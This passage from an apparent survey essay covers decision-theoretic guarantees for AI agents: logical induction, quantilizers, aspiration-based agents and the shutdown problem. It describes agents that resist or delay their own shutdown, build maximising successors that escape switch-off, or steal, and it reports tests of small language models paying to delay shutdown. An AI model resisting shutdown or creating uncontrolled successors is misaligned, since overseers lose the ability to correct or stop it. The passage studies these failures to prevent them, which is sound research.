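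Suppose the prover has established that at least one of two sentences is true, but their prices are 20 and 30 cents. A trader can make a Dutch book by buying ten shares in each for $5 in total, because together the shares must be worth at least $10. If the reasoner never corrected the prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever and exploit the reasoner. The reasoner can lose money on such a trade any finite number of times and still meet the criterion.

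Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can satisfy the criterion, and that many other properties follow from it.

- The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of 1 for every theorem.
- If an efficient procedure generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if proving it takes far longer than n days. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before he could check them.
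- If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single firm and gives each trader a budget. Each day, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, they would trade at every price. If their orders must instead shift continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which they do neither.

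The drawback is speed, because no computable function can give a deadline by which the price of every provable sentence will be close to $1. If we had one, we could recognise an unprovable sentence by finding its price still too low after the deadline, and no algorithm can decide provability in general. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's runtime "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. By contrast, the company with ten routes can calculate its bound before the first delivery.

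### Testing promises of reward

Logical induction concerns beliefs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to the choices of an agent that faces a series of decision problems. In each one, the agent estimates its reward, takes one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

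A boundedly rational inductive agent competes with hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. This requires the agent to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of rewards below promises to grow without limit.

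The agent can meet both conditions by running an auction. Suppose that in every round it can take 0.6 for certain or bet on a remote binary digit of π and receive the digit's value. One hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.9, while another recommends the certain option and promises 0.6. Each bids its promise, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. If both start with a wealth of 2 and the first four digits are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the betting hypothesis wins all four auctions and its wealth changes to 2.1, 1.2, 1.3 and then 0.4. It can now bid only 0.4, so the other hypothesis wins with its bid of 0.6 and the agent takes the certain option.

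The algorithm also gives each hypothesis a small allowance in every round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so the algorithm sometimes tests even a discredited hypothesis again. With an allowance of 1/n in round n, and digits that are 1 half the time, the betting hypothesis would win on average fewer than 170 of the first million auctions.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option in each round guarantees a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of these amounts. A hypothesis that estimates the option's reward at the guaranteed amount never overestimates it, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. They interpret this result as protection against schemes for extracting money. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards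 are random, or merely look random to a reasoner with the agent's computing power. The agent learns to get at least the average reward of such options, although its definition does not require it to maximise expected utility.

Unlike low regret, the criterion gives sensible results when rewards depend on predictions of the agent's choice. In one example, p is the probability that the agent chooses the first of two options. The first option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is always worth p/4 more than the first. An agent that always chooses the first option gets 3/4, but its regret is 1/4, because the second would have given 1. An agent that always chooses the second gets only 1/4, but has no regret, because both options are then worth 1/4. Minimising regret therefore means choosing the lower reward. Some decision theorists would still defend the second option, because it is worth at least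 as much as the first for any prediction.

Two agents that follow the criterion can learn to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents can also converge to almost any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. The theorems don't determine which pattern will emerge or limit how long it will take. An agent that follows the criterion also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

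### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can satisfy any of these guarantees and still be ruined by one mistake. Suppose one of the delivery routes crosses a weak bridge, and on the third delivery the company's only van falls into the river. Every later delivery fails whichever route the program picks, so all the routes have a loss of 1 in every later round. Regret therefore stops growing, and after 10,000 deliveries it is at most 3. The company would have completed nearly all its deliveries if the program had avoided the bridge, but regret compares the routes only in the world where the van is already lost. The standard model excludes such cases by assuming that a choice affects only the payoff in its own round.

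A logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days. If an engineer relies on one of those early prices to decide that a reactor's control program is safe, later corrections won't help.

Bounded inductive rationality can even make the accident unavoidable. Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 0.6, and a hypothesis recommends the bridge and promises a reward of 1. If the agent never crossed the bridge, its average reward would be 0.6. Its estimates could not stay above 0.6 on average, so the hypothesis would promise more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, and the agent would have no test results to justify rejecting it. The agent therefore has to cross eventually to meet the criterion. Once the van is gone, every option gives a reward of 0, and the agent can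 easily meet a guarantee of 0. The criterion is explicitly myopic, since it covers only the reward from the current decision and ignores the effect on later ones.

No learning rule can solve this problem by trial and error alone. Suppose two roads lead out of the depot, one with a sound bridge and the other with a weak one, and the program can't tell which is which. Whatever rule it follows, if it leaves the depot, it will take one of the roads first with probability at least 1/2, and that road may have the weak bridge. It could avoid the risk by staying in the depot, but then it would deliver nothing. Maximising expected utility doesn't remove the difficulty, because the agent will choose the sound bridge only if its credences happen to favour it. To do better, the program needs information it can get without crossing, such as an engineer's report on the bridges.

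## Procedures that stop short of maximising

An agent can also reduce the risk of a disastrous mistake by not maximising its score, because the highest-scoring options are often those where the score leaves out something important. Some procedures therefore use a score without maximising it, or aim for a target instead. Theorems about these procedures bound the expected harm or guarantee that the agent hits the target on average.

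### When good enough is not enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they search until they find an option that is good enough. According to *We Are Optimizers*, an essay on the later debate, his main objection to optimising was that it demands too much and is purely theoretical. A woman who sells her house to the first buyer who offers £300,000 is satisficing. But if she stops only because she expects further searching to cost more than it would bring in, she is optimising with the cost of the search included. The travel program that booked the first destination to reach 0.7 was also a satisficer.

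If a satisficer finds an option that meets its threshold, it is guaranteed at least that much expected utility. But this guarantee doesn't limit how extreme the option can be.

The wiki article *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI system that has to paint one car pink. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximiser would prefer a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it might paint every car it could find in case something happened to the others. If the system instead accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it may paint one car and stop, but it may also paint them all.

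An agent that accepts any option whose expected utility passes a threshold will also accept gambles that almost always fail. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that is content once it expects to make nine paperclips. A reader points out in a comment that this agent would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. The agent would reject this gamble if it counted any outcome above nine paperclips as nine. But it could then expect nine only if it were certain of making at least nine, which again gives it a reason to take extreme precautions.

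### Drawing from the best of a trusted distribution

Satisficing doesn't specify how to choose among the options that pass its threshold. In 2015 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a rule for this, the quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions that the designer trusts, and draws one of these actions at random in proportion to its base probability. The agent imitates the base distribution when q is 1 and approaches a maximiser as q approaches 0.

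Suppose a charity wants a program to choose its fundraising campaigns. The base distribution describes how its staff would choose campaigns, and each campaign is scored only on the money it raises.

| Campaign | Base probability | Money raised | Probability with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.7 | $10,000 | 0 |
| Street collection | 0.25 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Gala dinner | 0.049999 | $50,000 | 0.9999 |
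| Fraudulent appeal | 0.000001 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

A maximiser would choose the fraudulent appeal every time. The quantilizer's top 1% contains the fraudulent appeal, and gala dinners fill the rest. Since the quantilizer draws only from this 1%, each action in it becomes up to 100 times as likely, so the one-in-a-million fraud happens on average at most once in 10,000 draws. The quantilizer raises about $50,000 per campaign, compared with $14,500 for the staff.

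To derive the general bound, write γ(a) for the base probability of action a and P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Quantilizing removes some actions and multiplies the probability of the others by at most 1/q, so P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

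The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. If a fraudulent appeal leads to $10 million in fines, the expected fine is $10 per campaign for the staff, $1,000 for the quantilizer and $10 million for the maximiser.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, says in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that quantilizing is also the best strategy with this protection. A rule that gives some action a probability above γ(a)/q would break the bound if all the cost came from that action. A rule that is safe for every possible cost must therefore keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q, and it gets the highest score by giving the best actions as much probability as this limit allows.

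A designer might instead subtract a penalty for unusual actions from the score and maximise the result. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, objects that such an agent still tends to choose a single action, which may be the one with the hidden harm.

### Choosing how selective to be

Carey also shows how to choose q. If the staff's hidden cost averages at most k per campaign, the quantilizer has a guaranteed value of at least its expected score minus k/q. The table uses k = $10.

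| q | Expected money raised | Limit on expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,501 | $10 | $14,491 |
| 0.05 | $50,019 | $200 | $49,819 |
| 0.01 | $50,095 | $1,000 | $49,095 |
| 0.001 | $50,950 | $10,000 | $40,950 |

The guarantee is best at 0.05, where the program holds a gala almost every time. A more selective program raises a little more money, but only by making fraud more likely.

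This calculation assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Suppose each gala also offends donors who would have given $1 million, while each street collection leads to bequests worth $200,000. Across the staff's campaigns, these hidden effects average about $50,000 each per campaign and cancel out. But a quantilizer with q at 0.05 holds galas and drops the street collections, so it loses about $1 million each time. Taylor's bound still holds, because 20 times the staff's expected harm of $50,000 is $1 million, but it is no longer reassuring. Carey concludes that if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but no worse than some fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising.

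### Where the base distribution comes from

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so it is useless if that distribution is dangerous. For example, if a robot's base distribution gave equal weight to every movement its motors could make, many of the highest-scoring movements might be harmful. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them, which makes the agent a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

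These probabilities are hard to estimate for rare, harmful actions, where they matter most. A charity with records of 5,000 campaigns can't tell whether its staff would commit fraud once in a million campaigns or once in 10,000. If its model wrongly uses the higher figure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may commit fraud once in 100 campaigns. A very accurate model causes a different problem. If it predicts almost exactly what a person would do in a situation, the top 1% contains little besides that action, so the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from.

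The program can draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score, so the designer doesn't have to write out the whole distribution. The chance of drawing a particular action is at most 100 times its base probability, so this method has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

The limit applies to good actions too. If the staff had a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of a brilliant campaign, the quantilizer would have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing it. *Mild optimization* raises a similar concern that, in the long run, a quantilizer may fall short of a good outcome because that outcome is currently very improbable.

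### How the bound weakens over many steps

Suppose a robot presses ten digits on the keypad of a safe, and the base distribution gives each digit a probability of 0.1. If the robot quantilizes each press separately with q = 0.1, and its score rewards opening the safe, it will enter the correct code every time. Random presses would open the safe once in ten billion attempts on average. Quantilizing makes each correct digit 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the full ten-digit code becomes 10¹⁰ times as likely.

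The harm here comes entirely from the combination of presses. If each press did separate harm, and the harms added up, the total expected harm would still be at most ten times that of random presses. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The robot could instead draw a whole ten-digit plan from the top tenth of all plans. Its chance of drawing the correct code would be at most one in a billion. But the robot would be much less selective at each step, because a q of 0.1 spread evenly over ten independent choices amounts to keeping the top 79% of the options each time. The designer therefore has to give up either most of the protection or most of the improvement over the base distribution.

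### Aiming for a range

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig works on agents that have a target but no score to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), which Heitzig co-wrote, gives the agent one or more quantities to track and an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. The set must be convex, so that any average of acceptable values is also acceptable. In one example, the aspiration is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

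Dima and colleagues' guarantee covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent never returns to a state it has left and knows the probability of every result of every action. If any policy can bring the expected totals into the aspiration set, suitable reference policies exist, and an agent that uses them will keep the expected totals inside the set. They have not proved a limit on how long it takes to find these reference policies, though in their experiments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

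With a single quantity, the reference policies are the ones with the lowest and highest expected totals. The agent uses them as follows:

1. It chooses an action by any method it likes.
2. If this action would take the expected total out of the range, the agent mixes it at random with an action that errs in the other direction.
3. After seeing the result, it sets a new range for the rest of the task, centred at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals still possible. If the range doesn't fit there, the agent shrinks it.

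Suppose the charity wants an expected total of $60,000 to $80,000 from two galas to pay for a new roof. The spring gala is equally likely to raise $80,000 or nothing. In the autumn, the agent can stop or repeat the gala, which would raise $80,000 if the spring gala succeeded and $40,000 if it flopped. Always stopping would average $40,000 in total, and always repeating would average $100,000. The middle of the charity's range, $70,000, is halfway between these averages, so in the autumn the agent also aims halfway between the totals it would expect from stopping and from repeating.

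| | After a success | After a flop |
|---|---|---|
| Raised so far | $80,000 | $0 |
| Possible in the autumn | $0 to $80,000 | $0 to $40,000 |
| New range | $30,000 to $50,000 | $10,000 to $30,000 |
| Probability of repeating | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Expected autumn total | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Here the agent always prefers to repeat the gala, so it stops only as often as the range requires. The expected total is 0.5 × $130,000 + 0.5 × $30,000 = $80,000, just within the charity's range.

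The charity may still be disappointed, because the actual total has less than a 19% chance of falling in the range. It is more likely to be $160,000 or $40,000, and the charity gets nothing one time in eight. The agent would do better to stop after a success and repeat after a failure. This plan averages $60,000, which is also acceptable, and raises exactly $80,000 half the time. The algorithm does not select this plan because the new range depends on what the agent can still raise, not on whether the charity already has enough.

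Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce the variance. A designer can also track a quantity that is 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, since its expected value is the event's probability. The charity could then set a minimum probability of being able to pay for the roof.

The guarantee also depends on the agent having an accurate model of the world. If the true chance of a successful spring gala is 0.2, the same policy averages only $50,000, and the algorithm does not correct this.

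With two quantities, the agent uses three reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle. It tracks where its target lies inside the triangle, and mixes its preferred action with others that move the average towards the corners. With d quantities, it needs d + 1 reference policies. It never needs an exchange rate between the quantities.

Even with a correct model, an agent can reach a moderate average by extreme means. A heating system could average 20°C by keeping a house at 0°C half the time and 40°C the other half. Dima and colleagues therefore use the agent's freedom to choose between actions to make it more cautious. For example, it can avoid states that would let it make the future very unpredictable, or stay close to a policy learned from people. They recommend choosing at random with a bias towards safer actions, because strictly minimising some measure of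 danger would be another form of maximisation. These criteria are heuristics, and the theorem covers only the expected totals.

### Whether these agents can suffer a sure loss

The charity's aspiration violates independence. A guaranteed $70,000 is acceptable and a guaranteed $160,000 isn't. But if each amount has only a 50% chance of being paid, the averages are $35,000 and $80,000, so only the second is acceptable. No utility function over money fits this pattern, so the agent doesn't have a maximiser's protection against money pumps.

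A comment on Armstrong's essay describes a satisficer called Sally who wants an expected nine paperclips. She goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and will offer her ten if she refuses. Nine meets her target, so she accepts. Her expected total before the toss is therefore 8.5, but it would be 9 if she could commit to refusing the first offer.

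A dealer can exploit this kind of contentment only up to a point. If Sally has 20 paperclips and accepts any trade that leaves her with at least nine, he can trade her down to nine but no further. She has then lost 11 paperclips by her score, but this loss doesn't matter to her if she really doesn't care about having more than nine.

A quantilizer that draws whole plans may draw one that leads it to fall for a swindle. If we treat being swindled as the cost, Taylor's bound limits how often this happens. If people would fall for the swindle once in 5,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will fall for it at most once in 50.

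An aspiration-based agent that has included the dealer's offers in its model will keep its expected total in the range whatever he does. But it may waste money as long as the expected total stays in that range, and sometimes it must. If the agent was certain to receive $160,000 and its range ended at $80,000, it would have to give away at least half of the money. The charity would probably prefer to keep that money, and if so, it should have specified a minimum instead of a range.

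### Whether they would turn themselves into maximisers

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build other agents, may not stay as its designer made it. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximiser is stable in what it values, because it would build only other paperclip maximisers. A satisficer would approve of a successor that satisfices, but may also approve of one that maximises, since it expects the maximiser to meet the target.

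Armstrong argues that becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way for a satisficer to reach its target. A maximiser's decisions yield at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, and an agent that can improve itself may find it much simpler to become one than to work out a complicated plan. In her game, Sally can reach nine only by becoming a maximiser or by committing to refuse the first offer. If she commits, she still plays exactly as a maximiser would.

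Several readers objected that a satisficer already sure of meeting its target has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong agreed, but replied that a satisficer may often not be sure of meeting its target. His argument shows that a satisficer could become a maximiser, but not that every satisficer would.

MIRI responds that handing a task to a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. A quantilizer will seldom hand over the task if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. But engineers often write programs that maximise something. If they would respond to a task by building a dangerous maximiser once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might do so as often as once in ten times. If the agent quantilizes each line of code separately, even this limit no longer holds, as in the keypad example.

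An aspiration with an upper limit gives the agent a reason not to build a successor that maximises the same quantity. A program that maximised the charity's income would average $100,000 from the two galas, which is outside the range. But the aspiration doesn't stop the agent from building a maximiser of something else, as long as the expected totals stay acceptable. Heitzig and his collaborators want people to write the decision algorithm by hand, so that maximisation can't emerge through training. They accept that the agent might still cause others to maximise, and that preventing this would take another rule, which they had not tried to develop when they set out the project in 2024.

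## Guarantees about shutdown

Some proposals give up part of utility theory to gain one particular guarantee, that people can switch the agent off. Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem in 2015 as one of building what they called a corrigible agent. As Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), such an agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. Elliott Thornley's narrower version asks for an agent that

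- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The last condition excludes trivial solutions, such as a program that never does anything.

### Why an agent would care about the button

Suppose a program is drafting a speech for a mayor. The draft will score 4 out of 10 if the program is shut down early and 9 if it is shut down late. The chance of early shutdown is 60%, so the expected score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. The program can spend some time on lowering that chance to 30%. This takes one point off the draft's score whether shutdown comes early or late, but the expected score still rises to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5. A program that maximises its expected score will therefore spend time on delaying its own shutdown. The numbers come from a test that Cullen, Garland and colleagues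 (2026) use in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

Suppose an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to press it. Thornley proved that the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. The proof assumes transitive preferences, backward induction, some weak conditions on lotteries, and that the agent cares only about what follows, not about having tampered with the button.

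An agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer either early or late shutdown. Suppose a program's draft is worth 4 if it shuts down early and 9 if it shuts down late. A designer could add five points for early shutdown to make the two outcomes equal. But if the program then found a way to raise the late draft to 9.1, it would have a reason to delay shutdown, and if the late draft fell to 8.9, it would have a reason to hasten it. Stuart Armstrong suggested a bonus that changes with the agent's estimates to keep the two sides equal. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that the agent would then act as if shutdown were impossible, so it would have no reason to keep the shutdown button working. A designer could instead make the agent prefer shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*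 (2024) describes such an agent, whose rewards are zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else. It is fairly safe but of little use, because it shuts itself down as soon as it can.

The designer could instead make the agent averse to tampering. Any behaviour fits some utility function over complete histories, including never touching the button, but it is difficult to train an agent to have that function. Thornley points out that what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it stays on by deceiving its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them. He therefore looks for a simpler condition that agents can be trained to satisfy.

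### Preferences only between equal lengths

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

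So the speech program prefers a late draft scoring 9 to a late draft scoring 8, but has a preferential gap between any early draft and any late one, however much higher one of them scores. An agent may still act to switch from one side of a gap to the other, as the woman with the watch did, so Thornley needs further steps.

1. A competent agent gives every length some probability, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero. Resisting shutdown therefore only changes the odds.
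2. Given three further conditions on the agent's preferences, POST extends to lotteries. The agent has no preference between a lottery over early shutdowns and a lottery over late ones.
3. An agent that has no preference between several prizes won't pay to change the odds among them. Thornley's example is a customer whose free ice cream depends on the spin of a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

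It follows that the agent never accepts a worse result in order to shift probability between lengths, a property Thornley calls neutrality. More exactly, suppose two options give positive probability to the same lengths. If one option is at least as good as the other given each of these lengths, and better given at least one, the agent chooses it.

| | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected score |
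|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 | 9 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 3 | 8 | 30% | 6.5 |

A maximiser chooses by the last column, so it accepts a loss to change the odds. A neutral program chooses by the first two columns and leaves the odds alone, because that is better in both.

The guarantee covers only situations where resisting shutdown uses resources the agent could have put into its task. Thornley expects this to be true of nearly all situations, since resisting takes at least some time and computing power. One exception is an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the shutdown button, and he suggests having several independent ways to shut the agent down. Another is an agent that would take its own survival as a sign that it is powerful. It might expect to achieve more after resisting and surviving than after merely surviving, in which case neutrality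 would not determine whether it resists. Thornley thinks such an agent would resist only openly and with few resources.

### What a neutral agent gives up

Neutrality also doesn't determine what to do when one option is better if shutdown is early and the other is better if it is late. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms within each length, and that training fixes a common scale across lengths. With two further conditions, he proves that the agent adds up its expected utility given each length and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the agent can earn $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. The first option gives $1 whether shutdown is early or late, for a total of 2. The second gives $0 if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses the second. It behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't influence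 when shutdown comes.

This agent can rank all the options it will meet in use, but it violates independence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the speech program gets the option it chose or a third option, which is equally likely to end early with a score of 4 or late with a score of 0. Leaving the odds alone now averages 4 given early shutdown and 4 given late shutdown, totaling 8. Changing the odds averages about 3.6 and 4.7, totaling 8.3. The program now changes the odds, although the coin toss added the same chance of the third option to both choices.

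Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%, and an agent that stays on earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but stealing earns a dollar more whether or not shutdown is immediate, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

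Thorstad compares this reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay tax because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be better off having kept the money. That argument is bad because it ignores the effect of paying on your chance of going to jail. He concludes that POST imposes a high "safety tax", and that designers can make the loss as large as they like by putting more of what matters after the point of early shutdown. The mayor loses half a point of expected quality even if she would have been happy for the program to keep going.

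### Training an agent to toss a coin

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and his co-authors reward them less for repeating a length. An agent moves around a small grid, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid several times and can't tell one play from another. In play number i, a coin of value c earns it

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier plays in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length.

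Suppose the agent plays twice, choosing between two lengths each time, with λ = 0.9, and always collects everything it can. The first play earns 1. The second earns 0.95 if the agent repeats its length and 1.05 if it changes. Without memory of the first play, the agent can't alternate on purpose. Always choosing the same length earns 1.95 in total, while choosing each length by a fair coin toss earns 2.00 on average.

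Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness as the expected share of available coins that the agent collects at its chosen length. They measure neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which for two lengths runs from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (both equally likely). They prove that, with more than one play, any policy that maximises expected reward is as useful and as neutral as possible on these measures. They also trained simple agents on one grid at a time. These agents learned both properties without needing many more plays than ordinary agents needed to learn to collect coins well.

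Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carries over to new grids. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices between better and worse results, with and without extra running time, and tested them on 500 other choices with new kinds of task.

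| | Neutrality before or without the new reward | Neutrality with it | Usefulness before or without it | Usefulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The grid agents with the new reward did worse than ordinary ones on the training grids but better on new ones, perhaps because randomness keeps them from memorising. Their neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, because with two possible lengths, an agent that pressed the button only 21% of the time would still score about 0.75.

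Choosing randomly between lengths is meant to produce an agent that won't make sacrifices to influence its shutdown. The language models weren't trained on such sacrifices, so *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests for them with 500 problems like the mayor's speech. Training cut Qwen's average probability of making a sacrifice to delay shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of problems on which the sacrifice was the most likely answer fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. In control problems, Llama was reluctant to delay shutdown even when delay improved the score at both lengths. It seems to have learned partly to leave shutdown alone, which is different from being neutral.

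These results are encouraging for such small models, but the theorem requires the probability of paying to be zero. If Qwen sampled its answers and had a 0.3 chance of paying in each of ten such choices, it would pay at least once 97% of the time. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would rarely pay.

### Paying before the news arrives

A perfectly neutral agent can still arrange to resist shutdown later. In an example that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, a program has earned $2 and is waiting for news, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the news is bad, the program will earn nothing more before a late shutdown. If the news is good, there is an 80% chance of early shutdown; otherwise, the program will earn another $3 before a late shutdown. It can build a robot now that will reduce the chance of early shutdown after good news from 80% to 20%.

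| | Expected total if shutdown is early | Expected total if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | $2 | $3.33 |

The robot raises the average in that column only by making more of the late shutdowns follow good news, without making good news more likely. The program would pay up to about 41 cents for this. But once good news has arrived, the program would pay nothing, because a late shutdown is then worth $5 with or without the robot.

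Agents that violate independence often pay to bind themselves in this way, which can lead to a sure loss. Suppose the robot costs 10 cents before the news and 5 cents after it. A program that predicts its own choices buys the robot now, because it knows that it won't buy later. Waiting and buying only after good news would have left it better off whatever happened. A fully resolute program would follow that cheaper plan, but it would then pay to resist shutdown, which neutrality is supposed to prevent. The milder resoluteness that protects agents with preferential gaps never overrides a strict preference, so it keeps the shutdown guarantee but leaves the program open to this loss. Thornley replies that people can make binding expensive, since the program wouldn't buy the robot at a price of $1.

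Successor agents are a more serious weakness. Thornley argues that copies of a neutral agent will be neutral too, and that building a capable agent without neutrality would give the first agent an alignment problem of its own. But neutrality concerns only the agent's own shutdown. Suppose the speech program could start an ordinary maximiser that would finish the speech if the program stopped early. If the score, after a one-point deduction for starting the maximiser, were 8 whether or not the program stopped early, the program's total across the two cases would rise from 13 to 16. The program would therefore start the maximiser, which might then resist being turned off. To prevent this, the designer would have to define shutdown to include every helper.

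### Deferring because the agent is unsure

Another approach keeps expected utility but makes the agent unsure what to maximise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented this approach as the off-switch game, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) develop in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In this game, a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a human, who may let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is.

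Suppose the robot is about to publish the mayor's speech. It thinks there is a 70% chance that publishing is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Publishing has an expected value of 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot defers to her, she will stop it only in the bad case, so deferring is worth 7. The robot lets her keep the off switch because it learns from her decision and loses nothing by deferring.

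But if the mayor gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, which beats publishing as long as e is below 46%. If the robot then learns more about her and thinks the chance of harm is only 1%, publishing is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will defer only if she errs less than 2% of the time. Over a long series of choices, the robot may therefore defer less as it learns. If it is very confident in something false that it has learned, it will go ahead when she would have stopped it. A successor that inherits the robot's beliefs will also inherit this confidence.

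Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational human. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will do so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. This condition is not sufficient, but it rules out systems that learn a single best guess of her utility.

They also find a use for incomplete preferences in the human. The mayor may be unable to rank a funny draft against a solemn one. If the robot's trainers force her to choose, she may pick differently on different days. The robot will then treat the reversals as mistakes, raise its estimate of e, and become less likely to defer. Letting her say she can't compare the drafts avoids this problem.

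Thornley and colleagues object that this approach needs an agent whose goal is to maximise the user's utility, and building one seems to require solving the alignment problem first. POST is meant for agents that have learned the wrong goal.

### Putting obedience first

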